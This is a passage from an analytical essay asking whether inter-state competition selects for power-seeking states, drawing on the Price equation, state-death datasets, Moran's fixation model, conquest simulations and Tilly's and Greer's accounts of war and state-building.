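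States pass on their traits somewhat more faithfully than corporations do, but they are no better at producing successive generations. Where law and offices outlast their holders, a state's traits depend less on one person than a company's do, although Napoleon's empire depended on Napoleon. Constitutions can even be copied word for word, as DNA is copied letter by letter. But Hodgson and Knudsen point out that bicycles don't reproduce themselves, and that what reproduces is a group of people who know how to make and use them. Similarly, a constitution copied without the judges and habits that made it work elsewhere may do very little. Few states have a colony that founded colonies of its own, and it is hard to find a line of descent even four states long.

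Generalized Darwinists reject the assumption that selection needs accurate copying. Aldrich and colleagues, who were answering critics in general and not Yudkowsky, argue that what matters is whether a bundle of heritable traits becomes relatively more common. They cite work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, which found that inaccurate copying does not rule out cultural adaptation, or even its accumulation. In a related dispute, Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz denied that populations of organizations can be Darwinian at all. Dollimore's *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique* (2013) defended the Darwinian view by distinguishing replicators from interactors.

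The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Hodgson and Knudsen hold that complexity can keep increasing only if copying errors are kept small, which is most of what Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky never denied that bankruptcy eliminates some firms. A commenter under his post pointed out that a single round of selection can matter a great deal without producing anything complex. The commenter imagined tiny self-copying machines with a circuit that limits their copying. If one machine loses the circuit, its descendants will multiply without limit, even though they are simpler than the rest.

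Schmookler's conquering tribe resembles that machine. It needs only a willingness to attack, neighbours who can't stop it, and a character that lasts long enough for its conquests to add up. It doesn't need intricate adaptations built up over hundreds of generations. Yudkowsky's argument therefore only slightly weakens the claim that competition can put aggressive states on top. It weakens much more the claim that competition has refined states over the centuries into efficient seekers of power. A well-designed modern treasury or general staff is mostly the work of the people who designed it, not of competition among states.

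### A marginal Darwinian population

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, allows for answers between yes and no. According to the review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he places Darwinian processes on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. A population's place depends on factors such as how faithfully its members inherit traits, how much they vary, and whether they succeed because of their own characteristics or because of their location. He puts reproduction at the centre of Darwinism, because nobody can speak of heritability or fitness without knowing who is whose parent, and he finds many puzzle cases about reproduction even in biology.

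States vary enough for Darwinian selection but meet most of its other conditions poorly. Location alone can do much to determine whether a state is conquered. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asks whether Switzerland and Sweden really escaped the German invasions that Belgium and Norway suffered in the Second World War because their foreign policies were so much better. If geography made the difference, Swiss and Swedish policies had no advantage that other states could inherit.

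*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats competition over reproduction as a core attribute of populations that undergo natural selection in the full sense. Great powers compete in this way for shares of influence, since one can gain share only if others lose it. They mostly don't compete for imitators, because a country can copy its army from one power and its courts from another. States are thus a marginal Darwinian population at best, and they come closest to the paradigm case where a few powers fight over territory and keep their traits for a long time.

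### How much of a change is selection?

The Price equation makes it possible to put a number on this. In Gardner's notation, slightly simplified, it reads:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of some trait in each state, such as the percentage of output it spends on arms, and *z̄* is the average of *z*, weighted by each state's share of influence. Δ*z̄* is the change in that average, and Δ*z* is the change in one state's value. Each state's fitness, *w*, is its later share of influence divided by its earlier share. E is an average weighted by the earlier shares. Cov is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when states with more of the trait tend to gain influence.

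The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The rest, which Gardner calls transmission, covers everything that alters the trait within a state, including learning and copying.

Suppose, using invented figures, that four states begin with equal influence. Each state's influence is multiplied by its number in the fourth column, and then the two lowest spenders imitate the others by raising their spending.

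| State | Share before | Arms spending before | Multiplier | Share after | Arms spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 2% | 0.9 | 22.5% | 4% |
| B | 25% | 4% | 1.0 | 25% | 5% |
| C | 25% | 6% | 1.0 | 25% | 6% |
| D | 25% | 8% | 1.1 | 27.5% | 8% |

Average spending starts at 5 percent. The multipliers average 1, so they can be used directly as *w*. Multiplying each by the state's original spending gives 1.8, 4, 6 and 8.8, which average 5.15, and subtracting 5 gives a covariance of 0.15. For transmission, A's increase of 2 points is weighted by 0.9 and B's increase of 1 point by 1.0. The weighted increases total 2.8, or 0.70 when averaged over the four states. Average spending therefore rises by 0.85 points to 5.85 percent, with 0.15 points from selection and 0.70 from copying.

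An observer who saw only the rise from 5 to 5.85 could not tell how much of it came from the survival of well-armed states, and could easily credit all of it to that. Average spending would also rise if competition favoured the states that spend least. If the multipliers were reversed, so that A gained a tenth and D lost a tenth, selection would contribute minus 0.15 and copying 0.80, and average spending would still rise by 0.65 points.

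Nettle makes this point with a simulation in which a thousand singers in each of twenty generations learn from five predecessors each. Songs become simpler in every version. In one, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget the difficult parts. In a third, they prefer teachers with difficult songs but forget so much that songs become simpler anyway. The three trends look almost identical. Nettle suspects that transmission causes much of the change in culture generally, and he would rather not call a process Darwinian unless selection has a prominent part in it. Aldrich and colleagues treat the relative importance of selection and transmission as an empirical question that doesn't affect their general principles. They can call the process Darwinian either way, but the realist needs selection to have a large part in it.

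The Price equation doesn't predict how large the covariance will be. As Gardner stresses, it is an identity that holds for any change, so the values of its terms have to be found independently. A positive covariance in one period may reflect luck, unless *w* is a state's expected influence rather than the influence it actually gained.

The result also depends on the unit of selection. Suppose A reached 4 percent by copying B, and that the members of the population are spending policies instead of states. The 2 percent policy has then died out, and the 4 percent policy has left two descendants, one in A and one in B. Their combined share of influence is 47.5 percent, so the policy's fitness is 1.9. Selection now contributes 0.60 of the 0.85 points, and transmission contributes only the 0.25 that comes from B's own move to 5 percent. Two historians could therefore agree on every figure in the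 table and differ by a factor of four over how much selection had occurred. For the claim that competition shapes states whatever their governments intend, the relevant figure is the 0.15 obtained by counting states, because A's government had to decide to copy B.

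## How often states die, and which ones

Competition can remove states with poor policies only if states die fairly often and their policies affect which of them die. International relations scholars had long assumed that survival was a state's main goal, but *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why.

### Fazal's count

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This clearly includes annexation, but also some foreign occupations. By this definition, Iraq died after the American invasion of 2003, even though its borders did not change.

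Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. That makes about 43 deaths. About a quarter of all states died violently in those years. In *State Death* (2007), Fazal finds that nearly half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Violent deaths almost stopped after 1945, so the critics are right that states rarely die if they mean the period since then, but not the century before it.

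However, Fazal reports that about half the states that have died violently since 1816 later regained their independence. She codes the Netherlands as having died in 1940, but five years later the Dutch had regained their monarchy, their parliament and most of their old laws. A death of this kind removes a state's traits from the population only briefly. Fazal also finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of a state's return. To that extent, survival depends on how strongly people are attached to their country, which is a different trait from a government's pursuit of power.

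Fazal used event history analysis to find out which states die. This method follows each state year by year and estimates how its risk of dying changes with its characteristics. It suits the problem because most states are still alive when the data end, so their full lifespans are unknown. She accounted for each state's power and alliances, and for the change after 1945.

She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than others. Both rivals might be content to leave the buffer independent, but each fears that the other will take it first, and neither can convincingly promise not to. Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. A buffer's own conduct does little to remove this danger.

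She also found that the relationship between power and survival is "tenuous". This result is more damaging to the selection argument, because Waltz's reasoning depends on states that attend to their strength lasting longer than states that neglect it. Using a much larger set of cases, Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) similarly finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death, and that states that win conflicts do not survive longer.

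A realist could still object to how scholars measure power. If they measure it as a share of the world's total, Belgium may look stronger than Paraguay, although Belgium had Germany next door. A threatened state needs to be strong relative to the neighbour that might attack it, and this relative strength could have a strong effect on survival even if power in general has a weak one. Lemke's evidence also gives the realist some support. In a note on the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reports that defeat does raise a state's risk of death. Together, the two findings suggest that, in terms of survival, states have more to lose than to gain by fighting. That would favour states that can avoid defeat, including those that avoid war altogether.

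Scholars disagree about whether being a buffer itself causes state death. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, argue that territorial disputes raise the stakes of a conflict, and find that involvement in such a dispute reliably predicts state death. These disputes might explain Fazal's result if rivals tend to quarrel over the land between them. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter in Lemke's book, tests that possibility and finds strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous, but none that territorial disagreements are the underlying cause. It also finds that buffers are more likely to lose wars, which helps explain why more of them die.

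### The list of states determines the death rate

Many studies of war take their list of states from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on international conflict. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* (Griffiths and Butcher, 2013) identifies two faults in that list. The list required states to have diplomatic relations with Britain and France, and it left out many middle-sized states before 1920, so it omitted whole regional systems. The paper's criteria added 100 cases, bringing the total to 363 states between 1816 and 2011.

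The new list gives a different history of the state system, starting with 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century through unification, conquest and accession to larger states, and reached its lowest point in 1912. States have multiplied since 1945. South and Southeast Asia lost states steadily during the nineteenth century, while in Africa new states formed as others merged or died.

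By a rough calculation, the rate of state death is nearly three times as high on Griffiths and Butcher's list as on Fazal's. Taking the number of states as 65, a third of today's roughly 195, Fazal's 43 deaths over 129 years come to about 0.5 deaths per state per century. Griffiths and Butcher list 363 states, so about 168 must have disappeared by 2011 if about 195 remained. If 160 of those disappeared before 1945, and an average of 90 states existed at any one time between 1816 and 1945, the rate is about 1.4.

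| List | Deaths, 1816–1945 | Average number of states | Deaths per state per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal | about 43 | about 65 | about 0.5 |
| Griffiths and Butcher | about 160 | about 90 | about 1.4 |

The average of 90 states is an assumption, but the gap remains if the average is 120, which gives a rate of 1.0, or 70, which gives 1.8. The calculation leaves out states that died and later returned, which Fazal's count includes, so the true gap may be wider. If every state ran the same constant risk, about 40 percent would die within a century at the lower rate and about 75 percent at the higher one.

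The larger list has since grown. Its second version, described in Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*, identifies 482 states between 1816 and 2016. To qualify, a state must have at least 10,000 people, control much of its territory and its foreign relations, and be recognized by other states. If about 195 still exist, nearly 290 have disappeared. Lemke also includes "territorial contenders" such as Somaliland, which hold populated territory without diplomatic recognition. He counts it as a death when such a contender replaces a government. Gleditsch thinks this may be reasonable, but asks why a regime change by a group that holds no territory shouldn't then count too.

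There is no need to decide which of these lists is correct, but the selection argument must use the same one throughout. Including small principalities and unrecognized polities gives realists a high death rate. But their theory is mainly about great powers, and the deaths of Indian or African kingdoms at the hands of European empires reveal little about what competition among great powers favours. A list of only large, recognized states suits the theory better, and its death rate is low.

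### Deaths that depend on location or recognition

A high death rate produces strong selection only if the states that die differ in their policies from those that survive. In a hypothetical group of a hundred states, half carefully maintain their strength and half do not. Twenty of the hundred, half of them careful, are buffers between rivals. Over a century, half of the buffers die regardless of their policy. Among the other eighty states, 15 percent of the careless ones and 5 percent of the careful ones die.

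Eighteen states have then died, seven careful and eleven careless. Careful states make up 43 of the 82 survivors, or about 52 percent. Almost a fifth of all states have disappeared, but the careful share has risen by only two points. If careless buffers had also been three times as likely to die as careful ones, the same eighteen deaths would have raised the careful share to about 55 percent, so counting deaths alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

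Selection could still act on states in dangerous places if some learn to arm and the others die first. But the policies it favours there may be of little use elsewhere. An island state that copied the army of a surviving buffer state, for example, would pay for protection it did not need.

Recognition also affected which states survived. Fazal finds that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states with no more than commercial treaties with an imperial power were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted its consulates and embassies. Britain made treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, which many Indian leaders took as recognition of their statehood, but it never established diplomatic missions there, an omission that often preceded invasion.

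*Anomaly and Commonplace in European Political Expansion*, published by the sociologist David Strang in 1991, compares realist and institutional explanations of that expansion. Realists expect European states to take whatever they are strong enough to take, while institutionalists expect them to treat polities they recognize as fellow states differently from other polities. Lemke's results bear on the same question, and Gleditsch judges them more consistent with the English school, a tradition that sees states as members of a society with rules, than with realism.

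The effect of recognition helps explain why the lists give such different rates. A list that includes only states that had diplomatic relations with Britain and France leaves out many of the states those two countries were most likely to conquer. It therefore understates how often states died and how much their survival depended on how Europeans regarded them.

Governments could act to win recognition. Japan adopted European legal codes in the nineteenth century and Siam did so early in the twentieth, partly to persuade European governments to treat them as equals, and both stayed independent. If adopting the codes helped, competition did favour a policy. But that policy was to meet the standards of states that could conquer them, and Siam stayed independent without becoming a great power.

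### Deaths that come in waves

Deaths were also unevenly spread over time. The legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall draws on, compares the record to "punctuated equilibrium", the theory in biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. Few states died in most decades, but Setear identifies waves of deaths around the unification of Italy and the Franco-Prussian War, and around the Second World War. Rendall adds the First World War, because major governments collapsed then too.

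Setear doubts that Switzerland and Sweden survived because their foreign policies were better than those of Belgium and Norway, and the wartime record supports this doubt. All four declared neutrality in 1939, but Germany invaded Norway and Belgium the following spring. Norway had the Atlantic coast and the port that shipped Swedish iron ore in winter, and Belgium lay on the way to France, which also fell despite being a great power.

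Policy played some part. The Swiss had mobilized a large army and could have blocked the Alpine tunnels, which made their country less attractive to invade. Sweden kept selling iron ore to Germany and let German troops cross its territory by rail. But these two policies have little in common, and Sweden's was closer to accommodation than to the pursuit of power. If the German general staff had planned a different route to France, or if the ore had been in Norway, historians might now be explaining why Belgian neutrality was wise.

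The number of deaths is also misleading as evidence because deaths come in waves. If one aggressor overruns six neighbours in two years, the six deaths depend largely on one government's decision and one army's success, so they are not six separate tests of whether neutrality or rearmament works. Between waves, governments can neglect their defences for decades without being tested, and by the next war the danger may have changed, as it had for a city saved by its fortress in 1650 but exposed to bombers in 1940. Setear points out that a realist who relies on severe selection in the past must assume that the traits that help states survive stay largely the same for centuries.

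### Few deaths and many births since 1945

Governments have kept taking land since 1945, even though state death has declined. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, aggressors often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have usually seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and Altman finds that seizures of such places have not declined.

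*The Return of Conquest?* names some exceptions to the decline in conquests of whole states, including North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's attempt to annex Kuwait in 1990. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an outlier among recent violations because Russia tried to capture an entire country. Altman's evidence limits how much competition over land can change states' relative power. A state that loses an empty island or a strip of desert keeps nearly all its people and wealth, and its rival gains very little, so even repeated losses over fifty years could leave it about as powerful as before.

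Organisms produce far more young than can survive. Penrose objected that firms need not do so, and Rendall thinks this objection applies even more strongly to states. He cites Setear's finding that births of states have vastly outnumbered deaths. When colonial empires broke up, dozens of countries became independent, and hardly any existing state had to disappear to make room for them.

Penrose's objection is weaker for the nineteenth century. A market can grow to hold more firms, but land is limited, so a state that expands can crowd out its neighbours without producing any offspring. The fall in the number of states between 1816 and 1912 shows that this pressure can remove a large part of the population. But the pressure came from the growth of existing states rather than a surplus of new ones, so no steady supply of new competitors replaced those that disappeared.

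### Waltz's reply and the list of great powers

In response to the objection that few states die, Waltz argued that bankruptcy is also rare in a market with a few giant firms, but the firms' "fortunes nevertheless rise and fall". Great powers likewise gain and lose rank, and he expected the fittest to reach the top more often and stay there longer. Rendall calls this a good reply and builds on it in his own account of fitness as expected influence. He also notes that it changes the meaning of fitness from a propensity to survive to a propensity to rise and remain at the top.

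The reply implies that states should become great powers and lose that status fairly often, and that policy should help explain which ones do. Historians disagree about some cases but generally agree that the great powers in 1815 were Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia. They usually add Italy after its unification in 1861, the United States after its victory over Spain in 1898, Japan after it defeated Russia in 1905, and China after 1949. Austria-Hungary left the list when it broke up in 1918, Italy in 1943, and Germany and Japan in 1945.

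The list of great powers had four entries and four exits in two centuries. With about six great powers at any one time, each lost its rank about 0.33 times per century on average. Even if Britain and France also left the list after the Second World War, as some historians think, the rate rises only to 0.5, about the rate at which Fazal's states died before 1945. Since 1949 the list has hardly changed, apart from the possible demotions of Britain and France and the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose place Russia largely took. Waltz's reply is therefore least helpful for the period in which states stopped dying.

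The exits also came in waves. All four followed defeat in a world war, and a single coalition defeated three of the states, Italy, Germany and Japan, which had been trying to expand. Expansion had also helped each of them become a great power, since Piedmont and Prussia unified Italy and Germany partly by war and Japan had beaten China and Russia. The same kind of policy therefore explains both entries and exits, so it is hard to tell from this short list whether selection favored expansion or worked against it.

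Population size explains a good deal that policy does not. Around 1700 Sweden and the Netherlands had about two million people each, and France had about twenty million. Both small states held their own for a time with better finances or a better army, but larger states could copy these methods more easily than a small state could match their populations. Once they had done so, a country of two million struggled to stay at the top. Few countries could match the later populations of the United States and China. Sweden and the Netherlands were no worse off for leaving the contest if survival is the measure. Rendall names both, with Spain and Portugal, among states that gave up great-power competition and survived while stronger states collapsed.

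A defender of Waltz can answer that entries and exits are too coarse a measure, since a state may decline for decades without leaving the list. Britain lost economic ground to the United States and Germany long before anybody questioned its rank. Shares of world output or military strength change every year, so selection could act through them far more often than through the eight events on the list. This is the best form of Waltz's reply, and it can be tested as the Price equation requires, by checking whether states with a given policy gained share faster than similar states without it. The answer for power-seeking is not obvious. West Germany and Japan regained a large share of world production after 1945 without trying to conquer anyone, while the Soviet Union spent heavily on its armed forces and broke up.

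## How much chance decides when states are few

Even if careful states are safer than careless ones, a small group of states may not show it. Suppose each careful state has a 10 percent chance of dying within a century, and each careless state a 20 percent chance. In a group with five of each kind, the careless lose more members in only about 49 percent of centuries. The two kinds lose equal numbers in 34 percent, and the careful lose more in the remaining 17 percent. With a hundred states of each kind and the same risks, the careless would lose more about 97 percent of the time, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a larger group.

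The world has about two hundred states and fewer than ten great powers, both small populations by a biologist's standards. Big wars are even rarer. Lewis Richardson grouped the violent conflicts of 1820 to 1945 by death toll, and Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, gives his totals: 188 conflicts with about a thousand deaths, 63 with about ten thousand, 24 with about a hundred thousand, 5 with about a million, and the two world wars with about ten million each. At those round figures, the world wars account for roughly 70 percent of all the deaths. If wars change the ranking of states roughly in proportion to their death tolls, most of the selection by war in that period depended on the outcomes of two wars.

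### The chance that a trait takes over

In 1958 the statistician Patrick Moran proposed a model that shows how much difference numbers make. A population has a fixed number of members, *N*, and one of them carries a new trait. In each round one member reproduces and one dies, and the copy fills the empty place. Death strikes at random, but a bearer of the trait is *r* times as likely to reproduce as a member without it. The rounds continue until every member has the trait or none does. The chance that the trait takes over is

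(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For a useless trait, with *r* equal to 1, the chance is 1/*N*, because each original member is equally likely to be the ancestor of all the later ones.

The formula depends on the fact that whenever the number of bearers changes, the odds are *r* to 1 that it goes up. If *r* is 1.1, about 52 percent of changes are increases, so a lone bearer has about a 48 percent chance of vanishing at the first change, before its advantage has had time to matter. Most useful traits disappear early in this way, even in very large populations.

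| Relative fitness of the trait | Chance of takeover, 10 members | Chance of takeover, 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (harmful) | 6% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 1.0 (useless) | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 15% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 33% |

Useless and harmful traits can spread in small groups, as can helpful ones. A helpful trait is slightly more likely to take over a group of ten than a group of two hundred. Among two hundred members, a trait with a 10 percent advantage is 18 times as likely to take over as a useless one, but among ten members it is only one and a half times as likely. A trait that reduces its bearer's fitness by a tenth still takes over the group of ten about one time in 17.

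Chance matters most to anyone who has to infer from the survivors which traits helped, as historians of the great powers do. If useless traits and traits with a 10 percent advantage arise equally often, then among two hundred states about 95 percent of the traits that spread to every state are helpful. Among ten states the figure is about 60 percent, so a historian who assumed that every universal trait had helped its bearers would be wrong about two times in five.

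When states are few, chance can defeat a helpful trait even after it is no longer rare. If five of the ten states already have the trait, its chance of taking over is only 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for a useless one. If a hundred of two hundred states have it, it is practically certain to take over.

### Where states depart from the model

Unlike the members of Moran's model, states differ in size. A common way to allow for this is to square each state's share of the world's influence, add up the squares, and divide one by the total. If two states have a quarter of the influence each and the other 198 share the remaining half equally, the result is about 8. By that rough measure, this world of two hundred states is as exposed to chance as a world of eight equal ones, because an accident to either large state shifts the average more than accidents to dozens of small ones.

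In the model, any member's copy can fill any vacancy, whereas conquerors mostly take land next to their own. This difference doesn't affect the formula on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but other layouts do affect it. If traits pass only down a chain, from a leader to its followers, a trait reaches everybody only if it starts with the leader, regardless of its fitness. Imitation among states can work this way. When many governments copy one leading power that copies nobody, they spread its useless habits along with the ones that made it strong.

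The number of states also changes. When it falls, as it did between 1816 and 1912, a trait can disappear altogether with the loss of a few states. New states may also make a trait common whether or not it helps them. Dozens of former colonies, for example, began with the laws of the empire that had ruled them.

The formula's assumption of steady replacement fits states worst. A useless trait that takes over a population of ten needs 90 rounds on average to do so, and a slightly helpful one needs nearly as many. The great powers lost four members in two centuries, or one every 50 years. At that pace 90 rounds would take 4,500 years, so the formula describes the end of a process that has barely begun among great powers. A realist can shorten this estimate by counting reforms as replacements, since a government can adopt a rival's tax system in a decade without any state dying. But the trait's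 spread then depends on which rival the government decides to copy.

### States that conquer on a grid

A computer simulation can drop some of Moran's assumptions. The programmer divides a map among states and sets rules for when each state attacks and what happens if it wins. Political scientists have built such models since at least 1977, when Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka published theirs. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll followed in 1990. In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Cederman objected that conventional theory treats states as fixed units, and he presented "computerized thought-experiments" about how states and nations form and dissolve.

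How much luck matters depends greatly on how much territory a victor takes. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, notes that a victorious state takes over its whole neighbour in Bremer and Mihalka's model, but only part of it in Cederman's later model from 2003. Under the first rule, if 32 equal states fight in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and a coin toss decides each war, one state will own the whole map after five rounds even though its policy was no better than the others'. When a victor gains only a province, a state needs a longer run of good luck to conquer as much, and a real advantage has more time to affect the outcome.

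Conquest can also lead to more conquest, as Cederman points out in his paper on the size of wars, because a victory strengthens the winner and weakens the loser. The resulting chain of conquests lasts until deterrence or the difficulty of ruling distant land stops it. He compares this to a pile of sand on which grains keep falling. Observers can predict how often large slides occur, but not which slide comes next, because that depends on where and when each grain lands. Similarly, a theory might correctly predict that large empires will arise without predicting which states will build them.

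A single run of a simulation is therefore weak evidence of whether a trait is fit. The modeller has to run it many times and record the traits of the winners. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies*, which lists all three of these studies among its forerunners, says that most earlier models of large polities used few runs and measured only the polities' size. Size can show whether a few states come to dominate, but not whether they dominate because of their policies.

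A later simulation by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, did follow a trait, which was states' confidence in their own strength. Its map is a grid of 900 provinces, initially divided among 50 states. Each turn, a state collects one unit of resources from every province it holds. It then attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, if it thinks that chance is better than even. States see their neighbours' strength accurately but misjudge their own. A state with a confidence factor of 2 believes it is twice as strong as it is, and one with a factor of 0.5 believes it is half as strong. The factor affects only the decision to fight, since actual resources determine the odds of winning. The victor gains one province, and if that province holds the loser's capital, the loser's other provinces become independent states that keep its confidence factor.

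The overconfident states usually took over, even though the extra wars they start are against opponents stronger than they are. In most runs a single state ended up with the whole map, and the typical winner overestimated its own strength. Johnson and his co-authors varied the size of the map, the number of states (10, 50 or 100), how far superior resources guaranteed victory, and how much confidence varied at the start. In half the settings they also joined the edges of the map, which bears on Pepinsky's complaint that nobody had tested whether the shape of the map affected the results. They ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination, and averaged 1.6.

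Part of the explanation is what Johnson and colleagues call the "lottery effect". Overconfident states fight more often than others, so more of them are destroyed. But a few win several wars in a row by chance, and each victory gives them more resources for the next war. This supports Rendall's picture of great powers as gamblers, although in the simulation they are gambling for control of the whole world.

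The advantage of overconfidence also depends on the model's rules. When the modellers made fighting destroy resources, the winners' confidence fell as the destruction increased. If states are willing to attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states do best, because the others rush into wars they will probably lose. The model also allows several states to attack the same victim at once but gives the victim no way to form a defensive alliance. Johnson and his co-authors acknowledge that such alliances could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. Pepinsky's general warning that the data from a simulation "necessarily reflect the theory that the simulation is designed to test" applies here. In the simulation one state usually conquers all the others, which no state has done in the actual world, so the model leaves out something important.

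Still, the model is useful for thinking about chance. It shows that a trait can have a real advantage, visible over 8,100 runs, even when luck decides which particular state wins. Governments have only one history to learn from. In the single run that the paper illustrates, the strategy that took over exaggerated a state's strength about fourfold, far more than the 1.6 that was typical across all the settings, so a government that studied only that winner would have learned the wrong lesson. Johnson and his co-authors think that letting states copy successful rivals would just speed the process up. That seems right only if governments can tell which of a winner's habits made it win, which is hard to do from one history.

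### When an advantage is large enough

Population genetics supports, up to a point, the argument that luck decides close contests and that many contests between states have not been close. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift when the advantage, *r* − 1, is much larger than 1/*N*. With two hundred equal states, the advantage must be much larger than half a percent, which many traits might achieve. With six great powers, it must be much larger than 17 percent. Even a very large advantage does not guarantee that a trait will spread if only one state has it at first. In a population of ten, a trait that doubles fitness spreads to every member in half of cases, and one that triples fitness still fails in a third.

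But a trait may get more than one attempt. If a trait with a fitness of 1.5 keeps reappearing after it dies out, the chance that it has taken over a population of ten within five attempts is 87 percent, against 41 percent for a trait that gives no advantage. Small advantages can also become large ones if they last. If one state's economy grows by 3 percent a year and another's by 2 percent, the ratio of the first to the second will be about 2.6 times as large after a century. Good and bad years tend to average out over that time, so chance matters less in growth than in conquest, and it would matter still less if advanced AI gave a state a lasting advantage in growth. These are good arguments for selection of traits that make states richer, but weaker ones for selection of a taste for conquest, which exposes a state to a few very large gambles.

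The great powers provide little evidence about whether a given trait has such an advantage. If careless states die at twice the rate of careful ones, as in the earlier example, a historian would need to observe about two hundred states of each kind for a century to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Six great powers over two centuries provide only twelve such observations. Even if the careless states were five times as likely to die, with a risk of 50 percent instead of 10, the historian would need about forty observations. These figures also assume that each state's fate is independent of the others', which is untrue when one coalition defeats three of them in the same war.

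Looking at wars instead of deaths gives more cases. Johnson and his co-authors cite research finding that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and more than half since 1945. Governments presumably start the wars they expect to win, so even the better of these records overstates how well a state would do if it were generally ready to attack. The figures since 1500 are compatible with an advantage from starting wars. But a state can win a war without gaining influence from it, so they don't establish an advantage large enough to overcome chance among a handful of powers.

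The most convincing evidence would come from several regions that had little contact with one another, since each would be roughly a separate trial. A useless trait that starts in one of ten states in each region has one chance in a thousand of taking over three such regions. For a trait with a fitness of 1.5, the chance is about one in 26. Finding the same trait dominant in all three would be strong evidence that it was useful, provided that the historian had named the trait beforehand.

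## Whether war selected for stronger states in the past

Greer's three periods of prolonged warfare are the closest historical equivalent to separate trials of this kind. Scholars have argued longest about the European period. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his view of it as "War made the state, and the state made war."

### Tilly's account of Europe

Roads were too poor for a medieval king to govern distant districts himself, so he let vassals tax those districts in return for defending them. Tilly argues that as war became more expensive, kings needed more than this arrangement could bring in. They built offices to tax and recruit their subjects directly, although even in France the change was incomplete until after the Revolution of 1789. Tilly stresses in *Warmaking/Statemaking* that these offices grew out of rulers' search for money to win wars, and that rulers did not intend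 to create national states and seldom foresaw them.

That part of the account explains how war changes the states that survive. To explain which states survived, Tilly argued that costlier wars favoured large states and that conquest gave those states the means for further conquests, while many small states disappeared. He estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives a steeper fall, from as many as 500 to 30 over four centuries. The starting figure depends on how one counts the Holy Roman Empire, but both counts show a large fall.

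Tilly thought that states followed different routes. Prussia relied mainly on coercion, France combined coercion with capital, and rich trading cities could pay others to fight for them. He thought these routes eventually converged because war became too expensive for cities, and the armies and artillery of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries ruined Florence and Milan as independent republics.

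### Three regions that ended up alike

Greer's essay on The Scholar's Stage describes a similar pattern in Warring States China (471–221 BC), Sengoku Japan (1467–1603) and Europe between 1453 and 1816. Each period began after a large empire had collapsed and left hundreds of smaller units to manage their own affairs. At first, rulers shared the use of force with their nobles, and many people owed loyalty to more than one lord. By the end, governments taxed and conscripted millions of people through impersonal bureaucracies, masses of infantry had replaced small forces built around noble cavalry, and far fewer states remained. One of Greer's readers counted twelve states in China at the start, later seven, and finally one.

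Greer likens this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features in similar surroundings, as sharks and dolphins did. But Greer picked the three regions because they were alike, so their similarity is weaker evidence than if they had been picked without knowing how they turned out. One reader pointed to India and Southeast Asia, where the same kind of centralized state did not emerge, and attributed this to foreign conquest in one case and poverty in the other. Greer answers more generally that different systems of states favor different traits. That may be true, but unless someone specifies in advance which traits a given system favors, any counterexample can be explained away. The regions were also not entirely separate, since Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543 and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers.

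Central control also seems to have loosened once the fighting stopped. Greer thinks the Warring States were arguably more centralized than any Chinese dynasty that followed. In Japan, Oda Nobunaga's state was in many ways more centralized than the Tokugawa regime that ruled from 1603. Greer attributes this to Nobunaga's successor, Hideyoshi, completing the unification by negotiation rather than conquest. Selection among states cannot explain why government loosened in a unified country, because no rival states remained to select among. Rulers without equals nearby may have stopped maintaining such tight control. If so, war had kept governments strong by pressing rulers to maintain control as well as by removing weak states.

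### Large states across the Old World

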